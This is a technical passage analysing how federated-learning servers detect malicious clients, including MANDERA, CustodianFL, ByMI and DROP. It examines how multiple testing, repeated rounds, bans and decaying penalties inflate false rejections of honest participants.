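Clustering avoids an explicit threshold. In MANDERA, the server uses K-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance, to split the clients into two groups based on the two rank statistics. It then rejects the smaller group. Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of separating honest and malicious clients perfectly tends to 1 as the batch size and the number of parameters grow. They assume that all honest data come from one distribution and that K-means starts from a suitable position.

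The guarantee covers only rounds that contain malicious clients. K-means always returns two groups, so the server rejects at least one honest client per round even when there is no attack. If the honest clients form a single, roughly symmetrical cloud, K-means splits it near the middle and the server discards almost half of the updates. Every test of MANDERA that Zhu and colleagues reported had between 5 and 30 malicious clients out of 100, so none could have shown this problem.

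In those tests the server caught nearly every malicious client and rejected few honest ones, except when a small number of clients flipped the signs of their updates. Near convergence, an honest update and its flipped version are both close to zero, so they are hard to tell apart. The results were similar when each client had the digits of about five writers instead of a random sample. This heterogeneity is probably mild, since the clients differ in handwriting but not necessarily in which digits they hold.

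Clustering can reject many honest updates even when attackers are present. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests, FLAME caught most malicious clients but also rejected more than 48% of the honest ones. That figure comes from particular datasets and attacks, so an operator can't expect it to hold for other data.

Calibration measures the false rejection rate directly. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server standardises each round's scores by their median and scaled median absolute deviation. Before deployment, it collects these scores from training runs with only honest clients and fixes the threshold for deployment at their $(1-q)$ quantile. With $q = 0.01$, this threshold would reject 1% of the honest updates in those runs.

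Calibration requires honest scores in deployment to follow the same distribution as in the clean runs, and enough clean scores to locate the quantile, but the distribution need not be normal. To guarantee a false rejection rate of 0.00135 without assuming a distribution shape, the server needs at least 740 independent clean scores. Scores from one client over many rounds are not independent, so 740 updates from ten hospitals provide less information than 740 independent scores would.

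The rate $q$ is also an average over clients, so a rate of 1% can mean that five clients out of 100 lose 20% of their updates and the other 95 lose none. Clean runs may be hard to obtain, because someone must know that every client was honest. Researchers often tune thresholds on simulated attacks instead, where they know which clients are malicious. For *FedSurrogate*, moving one threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the false positive rate by 76% without missing more attackers. An operator who didn't know which clients were malicious could not have known which value to use.

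### Kick Bad Guys Out and CustodianFL

A server that tests clients in every round risks false rejections in every round, even though attacks may be rare. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a cross-round check that takes little compute to determine whether to test individual clients at all. Han, Wu and colleagues presented a revised version, CustodianFL, in February 2026.

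In the cross-round check, the server computes the cosine similarity of each client's local model to that client's model from the previous round and to the previous global model. If any similarity falls below a threshold $\gamma$, the server runs the cross-client test. Otherwise it accepts all the local models. The server always runs the cross-client test in the first round because there are no earlier models to compare. To save time, it uses only the second-to-last layer, which in one network has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters.

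In the cross-client test, the server computes each model's distance from the previous global model, $\ell_k = \lVert w_k^t - w_g^{t-1} \rVert$. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and sample standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances and removes every model above $\mu + \lambda\sigma$. In the 2026 version, the server handles attackers who adapt to the defence by using a reference that it builds from the current round with Multi-Krum, because every client knows the previous global model. The server also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that it applied the procedure correctly. The proof does not establish that the threshold is a good one. Clients can verify it in 3 milliseconds, but the server needs 33 to 100 seconds to create it.

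Han and colleagues give a bound on the false rejection rate of the cross-client test:

$$P(\ell_k > \mu + \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2} .$$

For $\lambda = 3$ this is 0.0015. The bound assumes that honest distances are normal with known $\mu$ and $\sigma$. That is plausible if the clients' data are similar, because a distance adds up many small squared differences. For dissimilar data, they argue that the central limit theorem makes local models approximately normal once there are about 30 clients. This is a mistake, because the theorem concerns sums and averages of many independent quantities, and adding clients doesn't change the distribution of any one client's score.

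The default is $\lambda = 0.5$, not 3. They chose it after trying six values with four malicious clients out of ten. At 0.5, the server caught every client that sent random weights and rejected no honest ones. Masking explains most of this result. The table gives the largest number of clients out of ten that can exceed each threshold at once, and the share of honest updates the test would reject if all ten clients were honest and had normally distributed scores.

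| $\lambda$ | Most clients that can exceed the threshold | Honest updates rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With four malicious clients, no $\lambda$ of 1.5 or more could have caught all of them in one round. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the four extreme scores protect honest clients from removal by pulling the mean far above the honest scores. Without an attack, the test removes about three of ten honest models each time it runs. The theoretical bound of 70% for $\lambda = 0.5$ is too loose to rule out much.

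The main experiments used ten clients, four image and text tasks, and attacks including random weights, all-zero weights, flipped labels and a scaled backdoor. With one malicious client, the method kept accuracy close to that of a run without an attack and did better than Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and three other defences. The comparison with Multi-Krum is somewhat unfair because Multi-Krum averaged only five of the ten models, so it discarded at least four honest ones per round. The flipped-label experiments used a higher $\lambda$ of 2. In a test on 20 real devices, five of them malicious, the method also withstood random weights over ten rounds.

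Han and colleagues also ran the method without malicious clients and with attacks in only some of the 100 rounds. They report that accuracy stayed about the same, but not how many honest models the server removed. Readers can't infer that number from accuracy or from the detection measure, which is the number of malicious models caught divided by the sum of that number, the number of honest models rejected, and the total number of malicious models. Without malicious models, the measure is zero whether the server rejects one honest model or a thousand.

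Whether the method avoids rejecting honest clients therefore depends on how often the cross-round check raises a false alarm, and the method does not control this rate. Han and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.5$ because the check succeeded at least 93% of the time with four of ten clients malicious. They do not derive a distribution for the similarities of honest clients. With ten clients, the server makes 20 comparisons per round, and a single low value raises an alarm. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of a low value, 18% of attack-free rounds would trigger the cross-client test. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the server would then reject about 6% of all honest updates. With 100 clients and 200 comparisons, 87% of attack-free rounds would raise an alarm.

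The real chance may be well below 1%, because the server compares whole models and one round of training usually changes a model only slightly. This also makes the check easy to pass. A change at right angles to the previous global model must be more than 1.7 times as long as that model to bring the cosine below 0.5.

The calculation also treats the alarm and the later rejection as independent. A hospital whose data regularly pull its model far from the global one is the most likely both to set off the alarm and to have the largest distance in the test that follows. It could lose its update in most of the rounds in which it sets off the alarm, even if false alarms are rare for the other hospitals.

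## Controlling errors over many clients in the same round

The familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection, grows with the number of clients. The server therefore needs an error criterion that covers all the clients to decide how strict each test should be.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

Both standard procedures start from p-values. A client's p-value is the probability that an honest client would get a score at least as unusual as the one observed, so a small p-value is evidence that the client is not honest. If the p-values are accurate, an honest client's p-value falls below 0.01 with probability 0.01, and the same holds for any other level.

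The Bonferroni correction keeps the familywise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one honest client, at or below $\alpha$. With $m$ clients, the server rejects a client only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Each honest client then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of rejection, and these chances add up to at most $\alpha$, whether or not the scores are independent. With 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the p-value threshold is 0.001, so the server accepts many moderately suspicious clients.

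Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed to control the expected share of false rejections instead. If the server rejects $R$ clients, of whom $V$ are honest, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$, and rejects the $k$ clients with the smallest p-values. Here are the five smallest p-values of ten clients, with $\alpha = 0.1$:

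| Rank $k$ | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The other five p-values lie between 0.34 and 0.95. Bonferroni rejects two clients and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects four. The third client's p-value is above its own limit, but the fourth's is within its limit, and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects every client, in order of increasing p-value, up to the last one within its limit.

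The FDR measures errors among the rejected clients as a group and is a poor guide to the risk that any one honest client is rejected. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all have p-values near zero. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Benjamini-Hochberg rejects all 20 and, on average, about 1.7 of the 80 honest clients, so each honest client faces an average false rejection rate of 2.2% per round. With 40 malicious clients, it rejects about 2.5 of the 60 honest ones, or 4.3%. Each malicious client the server rejects raises the p-value cutoff for rejecting the others, so an attacker can increase the risk to honest clients by sending a few conspicuously bad updates. Under Bonferroni, the rate would stay at 0.1% in both cases.

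If nobody attacks, every rejection is false, so $V/\max(R,1)$ equals 1 whenever the server rejects anyone. The FDR then equals the familywise error rate, as Benjamini and Hochberg pointed out. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the server therefore has up to a 10% chance of raising a false alarm each time it uses the procedure, and the chance of at least one false alarm can grow quickly if it uses the procedure in every round.

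The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent or to have a specific form of positive dependence. Scores from one round share a reference, so their p-values are at least slightly dependent. A version that works under any dependence divides $\alpha$ by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is about 5.2 for $m = 100$ clients.

### Why p-values for gradients are unreliable

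Both procedures depend on accurate p-values, especially small ones. Hotelling's $T^2$, the classical test for whether a client's average gradient differs from the others, requires inverting a covariance matrix with one row per model parameter. If a client has fewer examples than the model has parameters, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Simpler distances avoid the inverse, but their distribution changes with the number of parameters. It is close to chi-square with few parameters and close to normal with many, and the server has no easy way to determine which approximation applies.

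Even a modest mismatch between the assumed and true distributions can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose an honest client's squared distance is the sum of 50 independent squared standard normal values. It has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so a normal approximation puts the limit for a p-value of 0.001 at 80.9. The true probability of exceeding that limit is about 0.0037. With 100 honest clients, a Bonferroni test meant to keep the familywise error rate at or below 10% therefore has a rate of 31%.

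The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can reject far more honest clients on real gradients than on synthetic data. In *ByMI*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it with p-values from a normal approximation. On synthetic normal data, the false discovery rate was close to the 10% target. On gradients from MNIST images, with 22 of 149 clients malicious, the server rejected 133 clients on average, including about 110 of the 127 honest ones.

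### Byzantine Machine Identification

ByMI, short for Byzantine Machine Identification, is Qian and colleagues' own method, and it uses no p-values. Each client $j$ randomly splits its $n$ examples into two halves and computes the average gradient of each half at the same model. It sends both gradients, $g_{1j}$ and $g_{2j}$, to the server. From the first-half gradients of all clients, the server computes a robust centre $\hat g$, for example their geometric median. The client's score is the product of its two deviations from that centre:

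$$W_j = (g_{1j} - \hat g)^\top\, \Omega\, (g_{2j} - \hat g).$$

The matrix $\Omega$ usually just divides each coordinate by its estimated variance, so that coordinates on a large scale don't dominate.

With a single parameter and $\Omega = 1$, an honest client might deviate by 0.3 in one half and −0.2 in the other, for a score of −0.06. An honest client's deviations are independent noise, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. A malicious client whose data have a different average deviates in the same direction in both halves, say by 2.1 and 1.9, and scores 3.99.

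The same symmetry holds approximately with many parameters. Once the first half is fixed, $W_j$ measures how far the second-half gradient deviates along one fixed direction. The central limit theorem applies here because that deviation is an average over $n/2$ of one client's examples, not over clients. The deviation is therefore approximately normal, and it is centred on zero if $\hat g$ is accurate.

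Honest scores below $-\ell$ should therefore be about as common as honest scores above $\ell$. The server can't see which high scores belong to honest clients, but it can count the low ones and use that count as an estimate of its false rejections. It rejects every client with $W_j \ge L$, where

$$L = \inf\left\{\ell > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\ell\}}{\max\big(\#\{j : W_j \ge \ell\},\,1\big)} \le \alpha \right\}.$$

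The server estimates the share of honest clients among those it rejects and picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

Suppose 20 clients have these scores and $\alpha = 0.2$:

9.4, 8.8, 7.5, 6.9, 6.1, 2.3, 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −1.1, −1.2, −1.7.

For $\ell$ just above 1.7, no score lies below $-\ell$ and six lie above $\ell$, so the fraction is 1/6 ≈ 0.17. At $\ell = 1.7$ the lowest score is also counted, and the fraction rises to 2/6. The fraction stays above 0.2 for every smaller $\ell$, so $L = 1.7$ and the server rejects six clients. If the five highest-scoring clients are malicious and the client with 2.3 is honest, one of the six rejections is false.

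### How asymmetry weakens the guarantee

If honest scores are exactly symmetric about zero and independent given the first halves, the FDR is at most $\alpha$. Otherwise the guarantee weakens with the asymmetry. Let

$$\Delta_j = \left| P\big(W_j > 0 \,\big|\, D_1, |W_j|\big) - \tfrac12 \right| ,$$

where $D_1$ stands for all the first halves. This is how far the sign of client $j$'s score is from a fair coin toss once the score's size is known. Qian and colleagues prove that

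$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha(1 + 5\epsilon) + P\Big(\max_{j \text{ honest}} \Delta_j > \epsilon\Big).$$

If no honest client's score is more than 55% likely to have one particular sign, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ gives a bound of 12.5% for $\alpha = 0.1$. The paper is wrong to state the inequality for every $\epsilon \ge 0$. $\Delta_j$ never exceeds one half, so $\epsilon = 0.5$ would cap the FDR at $3.5\alpha$ under any conditions, and the paper's own experiments contain rates far above that. The proof gives the factor $(1+2\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$, which is at most $1 + 5\epsilon$ only for $\epsilon$ up to 0.1. Because the second term depends on the largest $\Delta_j$, a single honest client with a strongly one-sided score makes the bound useless.

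Within this model, asymmetry comes mainly from an inaccurate centre. If $\hat g$ differs from the honest mean by a vector $\delta$, the average honest score becomes roughly $\delta^\top \Omega\, \delta$, which is positive. Honest clients then have more high scores than low ones, so the count of low scores underestimates the number of false rejections.

Qian and colleagues' bounds on the excess over $\alpha$ contain a term at least as large as $\sqrt n$ times the error in estimating the centre. For a model with $d$ parameters and a malicious share $\varrho$, this product is about $\varrho\sqrt d$ for median-type centres and about $\sqrt\varrho$ for filtering, which down-weights updates that lie far out in the direction of greatest variation. Neither quantity shrinks as clients collect more data. Both centres also contribute a term of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of clients.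 This is 100 for a network with a million parameters and 100 clients. Calling ByMI "dimension insensitive" is fair for the symmetry of the score around a known centre, but the server has to estimate the centre, and the error in that estimate grows with $d$.

### Simulations and image data

In the main simulation, 1,000 clients held 200 examples each, and 5% of clients had data with a shifted mean. The target FDR was 10%. With 100 parameters and a filtering centre, ByMI had an FDR of 9.6% and caught 98.7% of the malicious clients. It falsely rejected about five of the 950 honest clients per round, or 0.6%. It caught all the malicious clients in only 57% of runs. When the server used only the direction in which the gradients varied most, ByMI caught all of them in every run, with an FDR of 9.3%.

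For the image experiments, a pretrained network reduced each picture to 20 numbers, and the clients trained a classifier with 200 parameters on these. MNIST was split among 149 clients and CIFAR-10 among 124, with 400 pictures each. About 10% of clients were malicious. In one attack they distorted their data, and in the other they sent the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.2. Each cell gives the FDR and then the share of malicious clients caught, in per cent:

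| Method | MNIST, distorted data | MNIST, reversed gradient | CIFAR-10, distorted data | CIFAR-10, reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI, filtering | 6.8 / 98.1 | 6.3 / 99.6 | 5.5 / 81.7 | 5.4 / 100 |
| ByMI, geometric median | 10.2 / 97.4 | 10.2 / 96.2 | 7.4 / 76.4 | 10.0 / 99.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, normal approximation | 88.3 / 99.9 | 89.2 / 96.2 | 54.1 / 84.6 | 79.6 / 7.6 |
| Ranking by Krum's distances | 27.1 / 93.8 | 75.2 / 31.9 | 52.5 / 59.4 | 78.9 / 26.4 |

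Some of the false rejections in the Krum row were unavoidable, because the server had to reject about 1.2 times the true number of malicious clients. On MNIST, this meant 18 rejections for 14 malicious clients, so even a perfect ranking would have had an FDR of 22%. The extra rejections don't fully explain the results for the reversed gradient, where most of the rejected clients were honest.

The choice of centre hardly matters with 10% malicious clients, but it becomes decisive as their share grows. For the reversed gradient on MNIST, Qian and colleagues found these FDRs at the same 10% target:

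| Malicious share | Filtering centre | Geometric median centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 37.3% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 66.6% |
| 40% | 11.9% | 60.3% |
| 45% | 18.7% | 54.9% |

The geometric median's FDR falls after 30% malicious clients only because there are fewer honest clients left to reject. With 40% malicious clients, the server caught every malicious client, but the FDR was 60.3%. Since 60.4% of all clients were honest, the server rejected practically everyone. A server that uses ByMI with a median can therefore do far more harm than one that uses the median for aggregation and rejects nobody. Another centre, which finds its weights by gradient descent, kept the FDR at 9.6% even with 45% malicious clients.

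### Ten rejections or none

The 1 in the numerator of the threshold formula makes the estimate slightly too high, but the proof needs it. The 1 also keeps the fraction from falling below one divided by the number of rejections, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the server must reject at least ten clients or none at all. With the 20 scores above, the server rejects six clients at $\alpha = 0.2$ but would reject none at $\alpha = 0.1$, even if the score of 9.4 were a million.

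Statisticians call this the threshold phenomenon. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) describes it for knockoffs, a method that selects relevant variables with the same kind of rule. Knockoffs, too, may reject nothing even when several p-values are far below the Bonferroni limit. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports the same weakness in FDR control with e-values, a measure of evidence that can replace p-values.

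The effect probably appears in one of Qian and colleagues' experiments. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 10% malicious clients, using filtering, and repeated the test 50 times. On average the server caught 70% of the malicious clients, and it caught all of them in 70% of the runs, so it must have caught none in the other 30%. With 14 malicious clients, the fraction is 1/14 ≈ 0.07 if no honest score is very low. A single very low score raises it to 2/14 ≈ 0.14, and the server then rejects nobody unless it can find 20 clients to reject.

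ByMI at $\alpha = 0.1$ is close to useless for a consortium of 20 hospitals because it rejects either at least ten hospitals or none. If the malicious hospitals are a minority, there are at most nine, so any set of ten rejections includes at least one honest hospital. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the minimum to five rejections at 0.2 and two at 0.5, but the operator must then tolerate a larger share of honest hospitals among those rejected. Bonferroni has no such minimum, but it needs the p-values that ByMI was designed to avoid.

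### Clients that choose their own halves

In ByMI's statistical model, a malicious client has bad data but splits them honestly. A client that can send anything could instead choose the two gradients separately, with the first-half gradient slightly to one side of the centre and the second-half gradient far to the other side. Its score would then be strongly negative, although the average of its two gradients would still be far from the honest mean.

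Such a client escapes rejection and also protects other malicious clients, because every very low score adds one to the numerator. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each one requires the server to find ten more clients to reject. One such client among 14 malicious ones would raise the fraction to at least 2/13 ≈ 0.15 and could stop the server from rejecting any of the others. The guarantee for honest clients still holds, since extra low scores only make rejection harder, but the attack could disable detection. Qian and colleagues leave attacks outside their data model, such as tampering with messages, to further work.

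Their model also assumes that all honest data come from one distribution. If a hospital treats unusual patients, its two halves deviate in the same direction and its score is positive, like that of a client with poisoned data. More data makes this worse for the hospital because the noise in its score shrinks while the systematic difference remains.

### Identify, prune, then average

After ByMI has removed the suspicious clients, the server can take the ordinary average of the remaining updates. On MNIST with 20% malicious clients and distorted data, the average after ByMI with filtering was less than half as far from the true honest average as the average after Krum's ranking. Qian and colleagues also report that, with 30% malicious clients and a stronger reversed gradient, ByMI gave higher test accuracy than filtering used directly as the aggregation rule. They measured the FDR only in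 the first iteration, although training ran for up to 2,000 iterations.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, use the test only once. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, is for networks without a server, in which each client exchanges models with its neighbours. It has three phases:

1. In the warm-up, the clients train with an existing robust method until the honest clients' models nearly agree.
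2. In the detection phase, each client sends its neighbours two gradients, computed on two halves of data it has held back. Every client then scores its neighbours as in ByMI and stops listening to those above its threshold.
3. In the optimisation phase, the clients train on the pruned network with ordinary weighted averages. They rescale their gradient steps, because some links now work in one direction only and some clients would otherwise have too much influence.

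Zhang and colleagues claim exact convergence. If the honest clients remain connected and no longer use updates from any malicious client, the average squared gradient over $K$ iterations is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K m_g}$, where $m_g$ is the number of honest clients. This average tends to zero as training continues, at the same rate as without an attack, whereas the robust methods used for comparison leave a permanent error. The result depends on the detection phase correctly identifying which clients to prune.

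A false rejection does less harm in this design than a ban by a server, because an honest client's information can still travel through other neighbours if one stops listening to it. However, the removal is permanent. The threshold formula also omits the 1 in the numerator, which allows a client to reject fewer than five neighbours at the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.2 but removes the protection against false rejections when there are few attackers. Suppose all neighbours are honest and their scores are symmetric about zero. The score with the largest absolute value is positive with probability one half. When it is, no score is equally far below zero, so the fraction is 0 and the client rejects that neighbour. The FDR is therefore at least 50% without an attack, against a target of 20%.

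The theoretical bound on false rejections offers little protection at realistic sizes. For clients with few malicious neighbours, Zhang and colleagues bound the number of false rejections by $2(\log m)^3$ once $m$ is large enough. In their experiments $m$ is 150, so the bound is about 252, which is more than the roughly 75 neighbours each client has.

The image experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with three attacks, three warm-up methods and five runs for each combination. Zhang and colleagues write that false rejections stayed below 20% of all rejections, but their results contradict this. The share exceeded 20% in ten of the 18 combinations with 10% malicious clients, in five with 20%, and in one with 30%. It reached 39.9% in one of the combinations with 20% malicious clients and 42.8% in the one with 30%. The missing 1 should produce this pattern, since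 it matters most when there are few attackers.

These false rejections reduced accuracy only slightly, since the images were distributed at random and the honest clients were interchangeable. With 20% malicious clients, DRSGD-ByMI reached 96.9% to 97.6% accuracy on MNIST. The improvement depended on the warm-up method. Under the reversed-gradient attack, accuracy rose from 10.9% to 97.4% with the weakest of the three methods, but only from 97.2% to 97.3% with the best.

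Missed detections did far more harm. In one MNIST setting with 10% malicious clients, 99.9% of honest clients identified all their malicious neighbours, yet average accuracy was only 78.8%. Both figures would be consistent with one client missing an attacker in one of the five runs, and accuracy in that run then falling to the level of guessing. Clients have no further defence after the detection phase, so one remaining link to an attacker can be enough to spread bad values through the network.

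An attacker can evade detection by behaving honestly until the detection phase ends. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether several rounds of detection could handle attackers who change their behaviour, and whether the method can work when honest clients have different data.

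## How repeated testing inflates false rejections

Correcting for the number of clients tested limits false rejections only within a single round. With 100 clients and a familywise error rate of 10%, Bonferroni gives each honest client a 0.1% chance of rejection per round. Over 500 independent rounds, the chance of at least one rejection grows to 39% for each honest client. How fast it grows depends on whether the server tests each round's update separately or keeps a running total of the client's scores.

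### A fresh test in every round

Let $\alpha$ be the per-round false rejection rate and $T$ the number of rounds in which a client takes part. If the rounds are independent, an honest client gets through all of them with probability $(1-\alpha)^T$, so its lifetime false rejection rate is

$$L = 1 - (1-\alpha)^T .$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, a client's lifetime false-rejection rate is 63% after 100 tests and 99% after 500. Sampling reduces the number of tests, but a client sampled in one round in ten over 500 rounds is still tested about 50 times, which gives a lifetime rate of 39%. Even the three-sigma rule, with normal scores and a known mean and standard deviation, reaches 49% over 500 tests.

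The formula doesn't hold without independence, but $L$ is still at most $T\alpha$. A server can therefore keep the lifetime rate at or below 5% over 500 tests by setting $\alpha = 0.0001$, whatever the dependence between rounds. If the tests were independent, $\alpha$ could be only slightly higher, at about 0.000103.

The stricter level makes malicious clients harder to detect. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations above the honest mean. If a malicious client's scores average 3 standard deviations above that mean, with the same spread, the server catches it in 75% of rounds at the lower threshold and 24% at the higher one. The stricter level also makes the threshold harder to set from clean runs, because a rate of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 independent clean scores.

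### A running total and a fixed threshold

A server may prefer to add up a client's scores, because a deviation too small to notice in one round can become obvious over a hundred. Let $z_t$ be the client's score in round $t$, scaled so that an honest client's scores have mean 0 and variance 1. After $t$ rounds the server computes

$$Z_t = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_t}{\sqrt t}$$

and rejects the client if $Z_t$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the scores are independent and normal, each of these tests has a false rejection rate of exactly 5%. The server, however, repeats the test after every round and acts the first time $Z_t$ crosses a limit.

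Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in 1969, with medical trials in mind. The middle column below gives their result for normally distributed data, as reproduced in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The right-hand column gives $1 - 0.95^T$ for comparison.

| Number of tests | Running total, tested at 5% each time | Fresh data, tested at 5% each time |
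|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

Repeated tests on a running total inflate the error more slowly than independent tests would, because successive tests share most of their data. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017) make this point about clinical trials in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, since every patient in an early analysis is also in the later ones. For a client, the correlation between $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$ when $s < t$. It is 0.995 between rounds 100 and 101, so the second test adds hardly any new risk of a false rejection, but it is only 0.32 between rounds 100 and 1,000.

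The inflation is slower still if the server records only whether each score was above or below the honest median. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces the 1969 false rejection rates for such yes-or-no data, which are 5.5% after ten observations and 22.7% after 100. A two-sided test at 5% can't reject anyone before the sixth observation because so few totals are possible until then.

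None of these figures levels off below 100%. Every tenfold increase in the number of rounds replaces most of the data behind $Z_t$ and gives it another substantial chance to cross the limit, and an endless run contains infinitely many tenfold increases. The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. With probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{|Z_t|}{\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}} = 1 .$$

The largest swings of $Z_t$ keep growing, though extremely slowly, so $Z_t$ is certain to cross any fixed threshold eventually and cause a false rejection.

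An operator needs to know the error over the planned number of rounds, so for training runs of realistic length, the table matters more than the certainty of an eventual false rejection. The expression $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$ reaches 1.96 after about 900 rounds but needs about $10^{39}$ rounds to reach 3. Chance crossings can come much earlier, but failure in an infinite run is not enough reason to rule out a three-sigma limit on a running total.

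Medical statisticians correct for repeated testing by making each test stricter. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson gave doctors a simple table of adjusted significance levels. For ten planned tests, testing each at the 1.07% level keeps the overall false rejection rate at 5%. This correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but other sequential tests do not.

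### Losing an update and losing a client

Over 500 fresh tests at $\alpha = 0.01$, an honest client loses only five updates on average if the server merely discards what it rejects. If the server bans clients at their first rejection, the expected number of honest clients it has banned after $T$ rounds, out of 100 that take part in every round, is

$$100\,\big(1 - 0.99^T\big).$$

Of 100 honest clients, an expected 50 are banned after 69 rounds, 63 after 100 and 99 after 500. Dependence between clients' scores within a round does not change these expected numbers. It affects only how the bans cluster, so a single bad round may remove many clients at once.

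A ban also prevents the server from discovering that it has banned an honest client. Suppose an honest client's running total has just reached 1.96 by chance. If the client stayed for the same number of rounds again, its expected total would fall to $1.96/\sqrt2 \approx 1.39$, well inside the limits. Wetterslev and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. Four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest together reached P = 0.05. Guidelines then recommended the treatment for ten years, during which nobody ran another trial against no temperature control. When a larger trial compared two target temperatures, the combined result moved back inside the conventional limits.

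Banning clients also changes the group against which the server judges the rest. Suppose a large population of honest clients has normally distributed scores that never change from round to round. Each round, the server bans every client more than two standard deviations from the mean, then recalculates both figures from the clients that remain. The first round removes 4.6% of the clients. This lowers the standard deviation, so the second round removes another 3.3% of the original population and the third removes 2.2%. The bans stop after removing about 15% in total. A fixed threshold would have removed only the first 4.6%, because the scores never change. The remaining clients are those with typical data, and a client that started near the middle of the range may later be near its edge.

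False bans can give the attackers a majority. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and escape rejection, while the server falsely bans 1% of the remaining honest clients per round, the expected number of honest clients falls from 80 to 20 in 138 rounds. From then on, a median or a trimmed mean offers no protection.

### Three strikes

An obvious remedy is to ban a client only after several rejections. With independent rounds, the number of rejections follows a binomial distribution, and a three-strikes rule bans an honest client with probability

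$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{T}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{T-j}.$$

If the server bans a client after three strikes, an honest client tested at $\alpha = 0.01$ has a 7.9% chance of being banned within 100 tests, compared with 63% if a single rejection is enough. Within 500 tests the chance rises to 88%, because an honest client collects five strikes on average in that time. A limit of ten would reduce the false ban rate to about 3% over 500 tests, but the rate would be 54% over 1,000 tests, so any fixed limit suits only runs up to a certain length.

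The server can use a more lenient test for each strike than for an immediate ban. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) applies this principle to online experiments, requiring a result to be significant at several interim analyses before it is accepted. The expected number of false strikes is $T\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching $m$ of them is at most $T\alpha/m$, even if the rounds are not independent. To keep the probability of a false ban to at most 5% over 500 tests, a three-strikes rule can use $\alpha = 0.0003$, compared with 0.0001 for an immediate ban. If the rounds are independent, it can use 0.0016.

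If rounds are independent, requiring three strikes in a row lowers the rate of false bans much further, to 0.05% of honest clients over 500 tests at $\alpha = 0.01$. But an honest client with a faulty camera may easily score badly three times in a row, and a malicious client that knows the rule can escape it by behaving honestly in every third round.

### Penalties that decay

A penalty score lets old strikes expire. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, use one in a defence against backdoors. In each round the server merges similar updates until two clusters remain and treats the smaller as suspicious. It then updates each client's penalty $\pi$:

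$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \pi + p & \text{if the update is in the suspicious cluster,}\\ \max(0,\ \pi - r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As Syros and colleagues describe the rule, the server leaves a client out of the average while its penalty is positive, although their pseudocode allows a higher limit. The server may also permanently ban clients whose penalty passes a set threshold. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so a malicious client cannot use earlier good behaviour to offset the penalty for a later attack.

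The effect on honest clients depends on the ratio $k = p/r$. Suppose the server flags a client in a share $q$ of its rounds, independently each time, and $k$ is a whole number. In the long run the penalties added must balance the penalties removed. If $\rho$ is the share of rounds in which the client has a positive penalty, then $qp = (1-q)\rho r$, so

$$\rho = \frac{qk}{1-q}.$$

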